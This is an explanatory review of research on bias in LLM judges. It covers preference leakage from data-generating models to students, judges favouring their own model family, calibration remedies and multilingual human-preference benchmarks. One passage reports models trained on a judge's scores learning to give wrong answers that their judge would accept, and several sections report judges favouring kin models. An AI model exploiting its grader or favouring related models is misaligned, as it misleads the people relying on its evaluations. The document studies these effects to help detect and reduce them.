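On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times to test whether the scores could be due to chance. The scores for the pairs GPT-4o and Gemini, and Llama and Gemini, were clearly above zero, but the score for GPT-4o and Llama was not. This test accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. Rewriting the judge's prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, but lowered their AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%.

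### Inheritance and model families

The other relations gave lower scores. All of these results come from Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as judges:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
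| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's responses generated the training data for a second student. GPT-4o or Gemini then judged the second student, which was never trained directly on their text. The leakage was nearly as strong as before, even when the second student learned from different prompts. A developer who uses training data from an open model can therefore pass on a judge's preferences without knowing that the open model was trained on the judge's responses.

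A judge can also inherit preferences from the model that generated its training data. Developers often train small judges on evaluations written by a larger model, and *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues) describes how such judges come to prefer the larger model's responses.

For the family test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training data, but the judges were other models from the same families. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the same-series judges, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the different-series judges. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in the score from 8.9% to 2.8% to differences in design and training data. But the different-series judges were also older and weaker. If both judges in a pair picked at random half the time, the gap between their win rates would halve, and so would the score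 if the students were evenly matched. The lower score may therefore partly reflect less reliable judging rather than a weaker relation.

### Training method and share of synthetic data

Leakage depended heavily on how the student learned. The 23.6% score comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the data generator's responses. The score was only 5.2% with direct preference optimization (DPO), where the data generator only chose the better of two responses, and a student already trained on human-written data learned from those choices. When the student wasn't trained but saw four of the data generator's responses as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

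These results suggest that leakage passes mainly through the text a student learns to imitate and less through the judge's choices. Using one judge for both training and testing is still unsafe. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores. A model was more likely to answer a new factual question, instead of declining, when only its own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. This held for 18 of 20 pairs of judges. If the training judge also graded the final test, it would accept many of the same wrong answers.

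Developers often mix training data from several sources. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 responses and set the share from GPT-4o or Gemini at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The rest were written by humans or by a variety of other models. Leakage rose with the GPT-4o or Gemini share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

They also conclude that smaller student models show more leakage, although the trend is uneven. Among Llama 3 students, the leakage score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, it was 31.1% at half a billion, 35.4% at three billion and 27.9% at 14 billion. Small models may learn little from the training data beyond its most regular features, such as formatting.

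### Judges don't recognise their students

A judge might favour its students, the models trained on its data, because it recognises their responses. Panickssery and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for why judges favour their own text. To test this, Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a given response came from a student of its own, and then which of two responses did. They also trained a small classifier to tell the three students' responses apart.

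| Model | One response | Choice between two responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 29.8% |

The classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The responses therefore contained clear traces of their source, but the judges didn't link those traces to themselves. Llama's 29.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because it detected a difference between the responses but attributed it to the wrong student. Asking a judge whether it's related to a model is therefore not a useful check for leakage.

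The leakage was smallest on maths questions and larger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good. This fits the idea that the judges respond to style. To test this directly, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove their style, format or particular wording while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

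| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cut the score by almost half for the GPT and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Some of this reduction may not come from the removed feature. When one model rewrites both answers, they also become more alike in other ways, which would explain why even a change of wording lowered the GPT and Gemini score by about a third. A rewrite that wasn't meant to remove any particular feature would have shown the size of this side effect. The remaining leakage may come from the content, such as which points an answer includes and in what order.

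A student can also inherit its data generator's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the judge answered each question itself and accepted answers that matched its own, including wrong ones. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider. A student that makes the same mistakes as the judge would be overrated in the same way, and rewriting its answers in another style would not correct that.

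### Calibration against human verdicts

The leakage score has no human reference, so Li and colleagues used a second measure to compare remedies. They collected pairs of answers with human verdicts from MT-Bench and two other datasets, and calculated

$$\text{Error bias} = \frac{N_{\text{judge picks target, people pick other}}}{N_{\text{people pick other}}} - \frac{N_{\text{judge picks other, people pick target}}}{N_{\text{people pick target}}}$$

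Error bias is the rate at which a judge wrongly picks the target, the model it is suspected of favouring, minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects the target. Suppose people prefer the other model's answer in 100 pairs, and the judge picks the target's answer in 30 of them. In another 100 pairs, people prefer the target's answer, and the judge picks the other one in 12. The error bias is 30% − 12%, or 18 percentage points. A judge that picks at random makes both kinds of error equally often, so an error bias of zero doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

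| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all pairs | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar examples and adjusts its verdicts accordingly. It worked far better than applying a single correction to all pairs, which made the bias worse. This suggests the bias varies by type of question, so a correction estimated on writing tasks may not work for code.

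It's unclear how much of this bias is preference leakage. The main text describes the pairs as containing an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, but the appendix says that one answer came from GPT-4 itself and the other from its student. If GPT-4 wrote one of the answers, an error in its favour would be self-preference. The fall from 17.8 to 7.3 shows that calibration can make a judge's errors less one-sided, but the appendix doesn't establish whether it removed leakage. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary.

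### Thin evidence from leaderboards

To see whether leakage affects published rankings, Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, and LMArena, where people vote. Three versions of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher. They conclude that leakage substantially affects real leaderboards, even more than self-preference does.

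The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The three Vicuna models gained four places in total, and the self-preference gain comes from a single model. The two leaderboards also use different questions, so many models would change places even if the judge had no bias. To show an effect, the researchers would have to compare Vicuna's gain with the usual shift among unrelated models of similar strength. A better test would have several judges grade the same answers, which Li and colleagues considered too expensive for a whole leaderboard.

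### A test with newer models

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching scenarios with feedback. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these scenarios and kept 200 for testing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the related judge and GPT-6.1 Sol the unrelated one. Both scored every answer from 0 to 1 on measures such as correctness and safety.

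DeShong and colleagues reasoned that if leakage grows with the amount of Claude's text, a larger training set should raise Claude's scores relative to GPT's for both students. On correctness, Claude's lead over GPT rose from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but fell from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Across seven measures and two students, nine of the 14 changes were statistically clear, three in the predicted direction and six in the opposite one. No measure showed the predicted change for both students.

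This is weaker evidence against leakage than it may seem, because all the students learned only from Claude's text. The test varied the amount of training data but not its source. If 1,000 examples are enough to learn Claude's style, leakage would already be present with the smallest training set and might not grow with more data. A student trained on another model's feedback, as in Li and colleagues' design, would have allowed a direct comparison.

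On correctness, Claude gave the fully trained Granite student 0.880, while GPT gave it 0.730. The three open judges in the study, from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, gave it 0.857, 0.927 and 0.950. Claude's score is the middle of the five, so the gap between Claude and GPT seems to come mostly from GPT scoring strictly. However, all five judges compared the answers with a reference that Claude had written, which could have raised every judge's score for answers that resemble Claude's.

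### Leakage in other languages

Li and colleagues also tested one language other than English. They trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese responses from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and used Chinese versions of both benchmarks:

| Language | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.9% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| Chinese | 51.8% | 12.3% | 32.1% |

Leakage clearly occurs in Chinese too, but the table doesn't show that it's stronger there. The score rose on one benchmark and fell on the other, and the Chinese training prompts came from a different collection. Rewording the judge's prompt had already moved an English score by 10 points.

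Low-resource languages may be more exposed to preference leakage. A larger share of their training data is likely to be synthetic, and few models know the language well enough to write the data or judge the result, so developers may choose the same model for both. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) reports that training on synthetic data in languages other than English is increasingly common, and that developers typically default to the largest available model to generate it. The effect could also be smaller in low-resource languages, because a judge that reads the language poorly might miss the stylistic habits that cause leakage in English. Nobody seems to have measured leakage in a low-resource language yet.

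### Choosing an unrelated judge

The obvious remedy is to use a judge that isn't related to the data generator. Checking only who developed the student is not enough. *CoEval* (2026) drops every judge from the same company as the model under test, but this would still let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's responses. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes judges from the families of both the student and the data generator. Its judges also never see the data generator's answer, because comparing the student's answer with it would reward imitation.

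When a model is trained on one judge's scores, developers can reserve a second judge for the final test. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to programs that rank children's stories by how well they reflect a culture. One judge scored the training stories, and a judge from another model family scored the test stories. The researchers didn't use the second judge to choose settings or decide when to stop training, so improvements that appear only in the first judge's scores can't raise the final result. They call the method leakage-free, but that depends on the two families having different biases, and the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama shows how hard this can be to establish.

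All these rules require knowing where the student's training data came from, which many developers don't disclose. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the teacher, the model that generated the data, from the student's behaviour. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared word sequences were unreliable evidence, but that students copied their teachers' grammatical patterns.

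Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they measure how surprising its text is to the two models:

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when a model predicts the text better. Suppose teacher A's text scores 1.2 with the earlier version and 0.9 with the student, while teacher B's text scores 1.0 and 0.9. The student predicts both texts equally well, but ℓ fell by 0.3 for A's text and only 0.1 for B's, so A is the more likely teacher.

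In a test with 19 students and four candidate teachers, this method picked the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version, the student's probabilities identified the teacher for 28.6% of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students, because some text is easy for any model to predict. The method needs the models' token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student, and it assumes that at most one of the candidates taught the student. It may therefore fail on students trained on a mixture of sources, where Li and colleagues still found leakage.

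## A panel of four model families: do judges favour their own?

An LLM judge may favour other models from its own family, for example when a large Qwen model grades a small Qwen model. Unlike self-preference, this involves answers the judge didn't write, and it can occur without preference leakage. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four families compare answers from those same families, and explained why the most obvious way of reading the scores gives the wrong answer.

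### The panel

The four families were Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. All date from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current judges, but the method works for any models. Each family answered 194 English prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench, a collection of real user requests. For each prompt, each family's judge compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both presentation orders, giving 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

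An answer's score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1 and each family takes part in three of the six pairs, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own output, but they don't say whether each family's large or small model wrote the answers. The main results come from the large judges, and the small ones judged the same answers in separate runs. If only one model per family wrote answers, either the large or the small judges must have graded their own text.

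### Comparing candidates or comparing judges

The support that judge j gives family c can be written as a sum:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is judge j's general generosity, b_c is family c's general strength, and γ_jc is the extra support judge j gives family c. In this design, every judge hands out the same total, so μ is 0.5 and a_j is zero. The b values add up to zero, as do the γ values for each judge and for each family.

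The obvious test of whether the Qwen judge favours Qwen is to compare its support for Qwen with its support for the other three families. For any family f, this gives

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The result contains b_f, the family's strength, so a fair judge from a strong family will look biased, and a weak family's low b_f can hide its judge's bias.

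The alternative is to stay with Qwen's answers and compare the Qwen judge's support for them with the other judges' support:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

All four judges saw the same answers, so b_f cancels and only the extra support remains. The table applies both calculations to the published support values, using the second column for the first comparison and the third column for the other.

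| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Other judges' support for this family | Difference between candidates | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

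Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi unbiased when we compare how each judge rates its own family's answers with how it rates other families' answers. This is misleading because Qwen wrote the best answers in the panel and Yi the worst, which inflated Qwen's figure and hid Yi's preference. When we instead compare how different judges rate the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi show the same preference. Across the four families, the comparison between candidates correlates at 0.95 with a strength rating calculated from wins and losses, while the comparison between judges correlates at −0.24.

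The other three judges favour the candidate's rivals, which widens the gap between them and the related judge. The second measure therefore doesn't show how far each judge departs from a neutral one. The related judge's extra support is three quarters as large when compared with the average of all four judges instead of the average of the other three.

### How firm the result is

On average, a family received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues had set aside about a third of the prompts before the analysis, and the difference on those was 6.2 points. The main judges ran in a compressed format that saves memory. When the small judges ran without compression, the difference was 6.6 points, but the separate results for Qwen and Llama were no longer clearly above zero.

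Other choices changed the size of the lift but not its direction. The lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points over 72 combinations of judge size, prompt source and treatment of ties. Removing the Qwen judge cut the lift to 3.7 points, the largest effect of any single removal.

The main significance test gives p = 0.0002, which is strong evidence that the result would hold for other prompts with these four families, but much weaker evidence that it would hold for other families. When the researchers shuffled the family labels instead, p was 0.038. Four judges can be matched with four families in only 24 ways, so this test can hardly produce a much lower value. As with Żatuchin's test of self-preference, stronger evidence would require more families rather than more prompts.

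### What the human labels can and cannot show

To check whether answer quality could explain the lift, Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers in language technology to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one annotator, whose labels hardly agreed with the others' (kappa of 0.14 to 0.18). The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.482. On those pairs, the panel of judges matched the human label 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label.

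The researchers then used a regression to predict a judge's support from whether the judge and the answer came from the same model family. The coefficient for a shared family was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them, so adding the labels did not reduce the preference.

The panel's design almost guaranteed the result of this check. Every judge saw the same pairs, and for any answer exactly one of the four judges came from its family. Whether a judge shares the answer's family is therefore unrelated to the answer's quality, so no measure of quality could have accounted for the lift. For the same reason, the weak agreement between the annotators matters little here.

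The labels would be more useful for finding out which judges are wrong. If people side with the related judge when it disagrees with the other three, the answer deserves the extra support and the others underrate it. The two annotators agree on only two thirds of the pairs, so this comparison would need more labels and better agreement.

### Predictable text as a possible mechanism

An answer of a given quality can be more predictable to one judge than to another. Models from the same family learn from similar data, so each may find the others' wording easier to predict. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLM judges tended to favour text they found easier to predict.

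To see whether this could explain the lift, they recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25.

They then added the difference in predictability between the two answers to the regression. The coefficient for a shared family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In a comparison that would otherwise be even, 0.299 corresponds to 57% support for the related answer and 0.116 to 53%. A measure of similarity in meaning and general style between the judge's and the candidate's texts did not predict support.

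The 61% drop does not mean that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Similar training could make two models write alike and also favour the same qualities in an answer. Predictability would then be a sign of this shared preference rather than its cause. Coefficients in this type of regression can also change size simply because another predictor is added. A better test would reword answers to make them more or less predictable to the judge while keeping their quality the same.

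### Why random errors can't explain the reversals

In 55.4% of pairs, the judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Random errors alone can't produce such a high rate. Suppose a judge has a real preference for one answer and picks it with probability p, independently and equally often in both orders. The verdict changes if it picks the preferred answer in one order and the other answer in the other order:

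$$R = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

With p = 0.9, the verdict changes in 18% of pairs. With p = 0.5, the judge chooses at random and the verdict changes in 50% of pairs, the most that randomness alone can produce. A higher rate means that the verdicts depend on the order itself.

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. Its verdict changes when it picks the same position twice:

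$$R = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This is at least 50%, and it reaches 100% for a judge that always picks the first answer.

| Judge | Verdict changed with the order | q, if position alone decided |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.8% | 0.88 |
| Yi | 53.4% | 0.63 |
| Llama | 47.3% | – |
| Qwen | 42.1% | – |

The average is above 50% mostly because of Gemma. The other three judges average 47.6%. Rates below 50%, like those of Llama and Qwen, could come from random errors, position bias or both.

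Averaging the two orders stops position bias from looking like family preference, since a judge that always picks the first answer gives every answer 0.5. But it also hides any family preference in pairs where the judge picks the same position both times. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders in only about a fifth of its pairs, so most of its judgments add nothing to the measured lift. When Awuni and colleagues used only consistent pairs, the overall lift rose to 21.1 points. This figure is not a corrected estimate, because the selection depends on the verdicts and keeps far more of Qwen's pairs than Gemma's.

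### Panel composition

Family preference matters most when one family dominates the judging, as is common in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 27 of 49 studies used only GPT models as judges.

Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a reference panel that had one judge from each family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different outcome from the reference panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Leaving one family out of the reference panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Using Qwen as the only judge changed 22.1% of outcomes, and using Gemma alone changed 58.3%.

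These percentages measure how much the choice of judges matters, but not how much of the difference comes from family preference. Gemma's figure probably reflects its position bias more than a preference for Gemma's answers. Any change of judges will also alter some close outcomes. To isolate family preference, researchers would need a second panel of the same size and reliability in which no judge is related to either candidate.

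A lift of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on a typical leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7. If only one of four judges is related to a candidate, its lift raises the panel's average by about 1.7 points, still more than the median gap. A panel with a judge from each candidate's family offsets only part of this, because some judges favour their family more than others do.

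### GPT and Claude judges with human scores as the reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had already measured family preference in a different way, with human scores instead of other judges as the reference. Nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained annotators scored each answer too. The researchers then fitted this model, where S is the average human score:

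$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

δ describes how strict judge j is, β describes how closely it follows the human scores, and η adjusts for the quality being scored. The judge adds γ to the scores of its own answers and λ to the scores of answers from other models in its family. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the other terms left out, the judge gives an answer with a human score of 0.5 a 0.65 if the judge wrote it and a 0.40 if it didn't.

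GPT and Claude judges gave extra points to other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so even small biases could change a ranking. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured.

The model has no term for the candidate's general strength, such as b_c in the four-family study, so only the human scores account for it. Those scores are noisy, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28. If GPT and Claude answers were better than the human scores show, judges from these families would look biased for the same reason that Qwen did in the first comparison. But the result was similar when the researchers used other models' scores as the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave extra points to the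 much older Claude 2, which is harder to explain by quality that the human scores missed. Adding a term for each candidate would show how much of the effect remains.

### A judge's sibling in medical questions

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used eight judges, two each from the GPT-5.6, Claude 5, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3 families. On average, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers write that they can't separate family preference from self-preference.

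Their published figures are enough, though, to separate a model's average preference for its own answer from its preference for that of its sibling, the other model in the family. Let x be how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and y the same for its sibling's answer. The family figure is the average of the two, so (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure of 1.22 places compares a model with the seven other judges, one of which is the sibling, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2.

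A sibling model from the same family favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did. A benchmark that stops models from grading their own answers but lets siblings grade them would therefore keep most of the bias. The averages may hide large differences between families, and with only two models per family, one unusual pair could strongly affect them.

There are no human ratings yet to check these rankings against, but *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) includes specialists' ratings. In that study, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its verdicts correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (Kendall's tau of −0.20).

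### The missing pattern in CAREBench

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested how models respond to prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was acceptable. The researchers plotted the failure rates under each judge and saw no strong sign that judges rated their own family's responses as safer than others.

That comparison mixes the judge's bias with the quality of the responses, like the first one in the four-family study. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, 58.0% under the combined panel, so it could judge its own responses leniently and still fail them more often than other models' responses.

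The preference appeared when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each candidate's failure rate. The coefficient was −0.350, so the odds of a judge rejecting a response were about 30% lower if the response came from its own family. A response with a 40% chance of rejection by an unrelated judge would have a 32% chance with a related one. The order of the models in the benchmark stayed the same.

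This is evidence of self-preference more than family preference. The regression covered five models, three of which were the judges, so every same-family response came from the judge's own model. The p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ was also calculated as if the 7,489 verdicts were independent, although only three models judged themselves.

### Very small effects in M-GATE

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found almost no family preference. Models translated English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three small judges then compared each original sentence with the version that came back and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. The table shows how much higher each judge scored models from its own developer, first on average and then relative to the other two judges' scores for the same response.

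| Judge | Difference in average scores | Difference on the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.284 | +0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.355 | +0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.181 | −0.001 |

Nearly all of the apparent preference disappears, because the three developers' models were good translators and the other judges gave them high scores too. Only Gemini's remaining preference is clearly above zero, and it's less than 1% of the scale.

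For the harder half of the sentences, Burkert and colleagues report a combined preference of 0.034 points, but the three judges' separate figures are −0.002, 0.024 and 0.001. The combined figure can't be an average of these because it is higher than all three. It may also reflect differences in the judges' general strictness, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Even 0.034 points is too small to affect the ranking of most models.

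The task probably explains much of the contrast with the other studies. The judges compared short sentences and, for most items, had a written description of the meaning to look for, which left little room for stylistic preferences. The judges in the four-family panel had to choose between two long answers to an open question. A slight preference can decide such a choice even if it would barely change a score on a five-point scale.

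M-GATE also doesn't show whether family preference grows in languages that a judge reads poorly. The translations passed through 29 languages, but the judges read only English. The four-family study can't show this either, because it used only English prompts.

### Similar models from different families

A family name is only a rough guide to how alike two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured functional similarity instead, meaning how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa, but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy:

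$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and n is the number of options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1%, so c_exp is 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.43. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the measure is zero for two accurate models whose mistakes are unrelated.

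Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Similarity between judges and models was measured on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues still found a correlation between similarity and the judge's marks when they held accuracy constant, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. The correlation was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and highest for three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. All nine judges date from 2024.

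The cause may differ from the one in the four-family panel. On exam questions, a judge that makes the same mistake as a candidate will accept the candidate's wrong answer, even if the judge has no preference for familiar wording. Either cause can make a judge favour a candidate from another company. Before choosing a judge, researchers could give it and the candidates the same multiple-choice test and calculate how similar their answers are. This requires only the models' answers, so it works even when developers don't disclose the training data.

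## PRIMEAPE: human labels in seven languages

The family-preference studies tested judges only in English. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, then tested twelve LLM judges against their preferences. The test set came out in November 2026, but the strongest judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

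### How people labelled the pairs

The English part has 125 instructions. Of these, 100 come from AlpacaEval, such as "How do polar bears stay warm in Arctic winters?", and 25 ask for a summary of a news article. The researchers and annotators translated 20 of the AlpacaEval instructions into each of the other six languages. Five models answered every instruction, which gives ten pairs of responses per instruction and 2,450 pairs in total. Annotators rejected 245 pairs, for example because a response was a refusal or the facts would have taken too long to check. The remaining pairs cover 243 instructions, counting translations as separate instructions.

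For each pair, one annotator chose response A, response B or a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The annotator also explained each choice in two or three sentences. One pair answers a question about Chris Tucker's first film. Response A names *House Party 3*, while response B names *Friday* and then contradicts itself by naming *Panther*. The annotator preferred A on truthfulness and overall quality, citing a source, and marked the other three criteria as ties.

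Fifteen annotators labeled the pairs, spending about 12 minutes on each. Each annotator first completed five training examples, which the annotation lead checked. The lead then reviewed the English, French and Spanish labels, and annotators reviewed each other's work in the other languages. In *An Annotator's Perspective*, Butenko (2025) describes leading the English part. Annotators could label at most 30 pairs a day, so that a few fast workers wouldn't dominate the labels. Some found naturalness hard to judge because current models sound so human, so the guidelines had them look for stock phrases such as "Certainly! Here's…".

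Only one person labelled each pair, so agreement between annotators can't be calculated. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) has at least three ratings per pair, but no written reasons. It covers 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, including Hindi in Latin letters and Swahili, but not Yoruba or Norwegian. Native speakers rated each response from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local facts, depending on the prompt. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for missing ratings.

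That figure is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that only 80% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. Given that finding and the published spread of ratings, alpha based on squared differences could be at most about 0.72.

On MENLO, judges did much better when they graded both responses in a pair together. GPT-4.1's grades implied the same win, loss or tie as the human ratings for 41.7% of pairs when it saw one response at a time, and for 59.2% when it saw both. Judges also overestimated how much a model improved with training. After Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write better in many languages, human raters in ten languages scored it 0.36 points higher than before, while the LLM judge that gave the smallest increase scored it 0.86 points higher.

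### Ties and macro-F1

On PRIMEAPE, 94.6% of the safety labels are ties, because most everyday answers are harmless. A judge that always answers "tie" is therefore right on nearly every pair without reading any of them. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving each label the same weight, however rare it is:

$$F_1(\ell) = \frac{2\,TP_\ell}{2\,TP_\ell + FP_\ell + FN_\ell}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} F_1(\ell)$$

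L is the set of labels, here A, B and tie. For each label, TP is the number of pairs the judge correctly gives that label, FP is the number it wrongly gives that label, and FN is the number it should have given that label but didn't.

Suppose the correct label is "tie" for 190 of 200 pairs, A for five and B for five. A judge that always outputs "tie" has an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for ties and zero for A and B, so its macro-F1 is 0.32. A second judge correctly labels four of the five A's and four of the five B's, but also labels 20 ties as A and another 20 as B. Its accuracy is lower, at 79%, but its macro-F1 is higher, at 0.48.

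The table shows averages over all languages and criteria. The majority-label baseline gives every pair the most common human label for that language and criterion.

| Judge or baseline | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.4% | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.3% | 45.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 44.3 |
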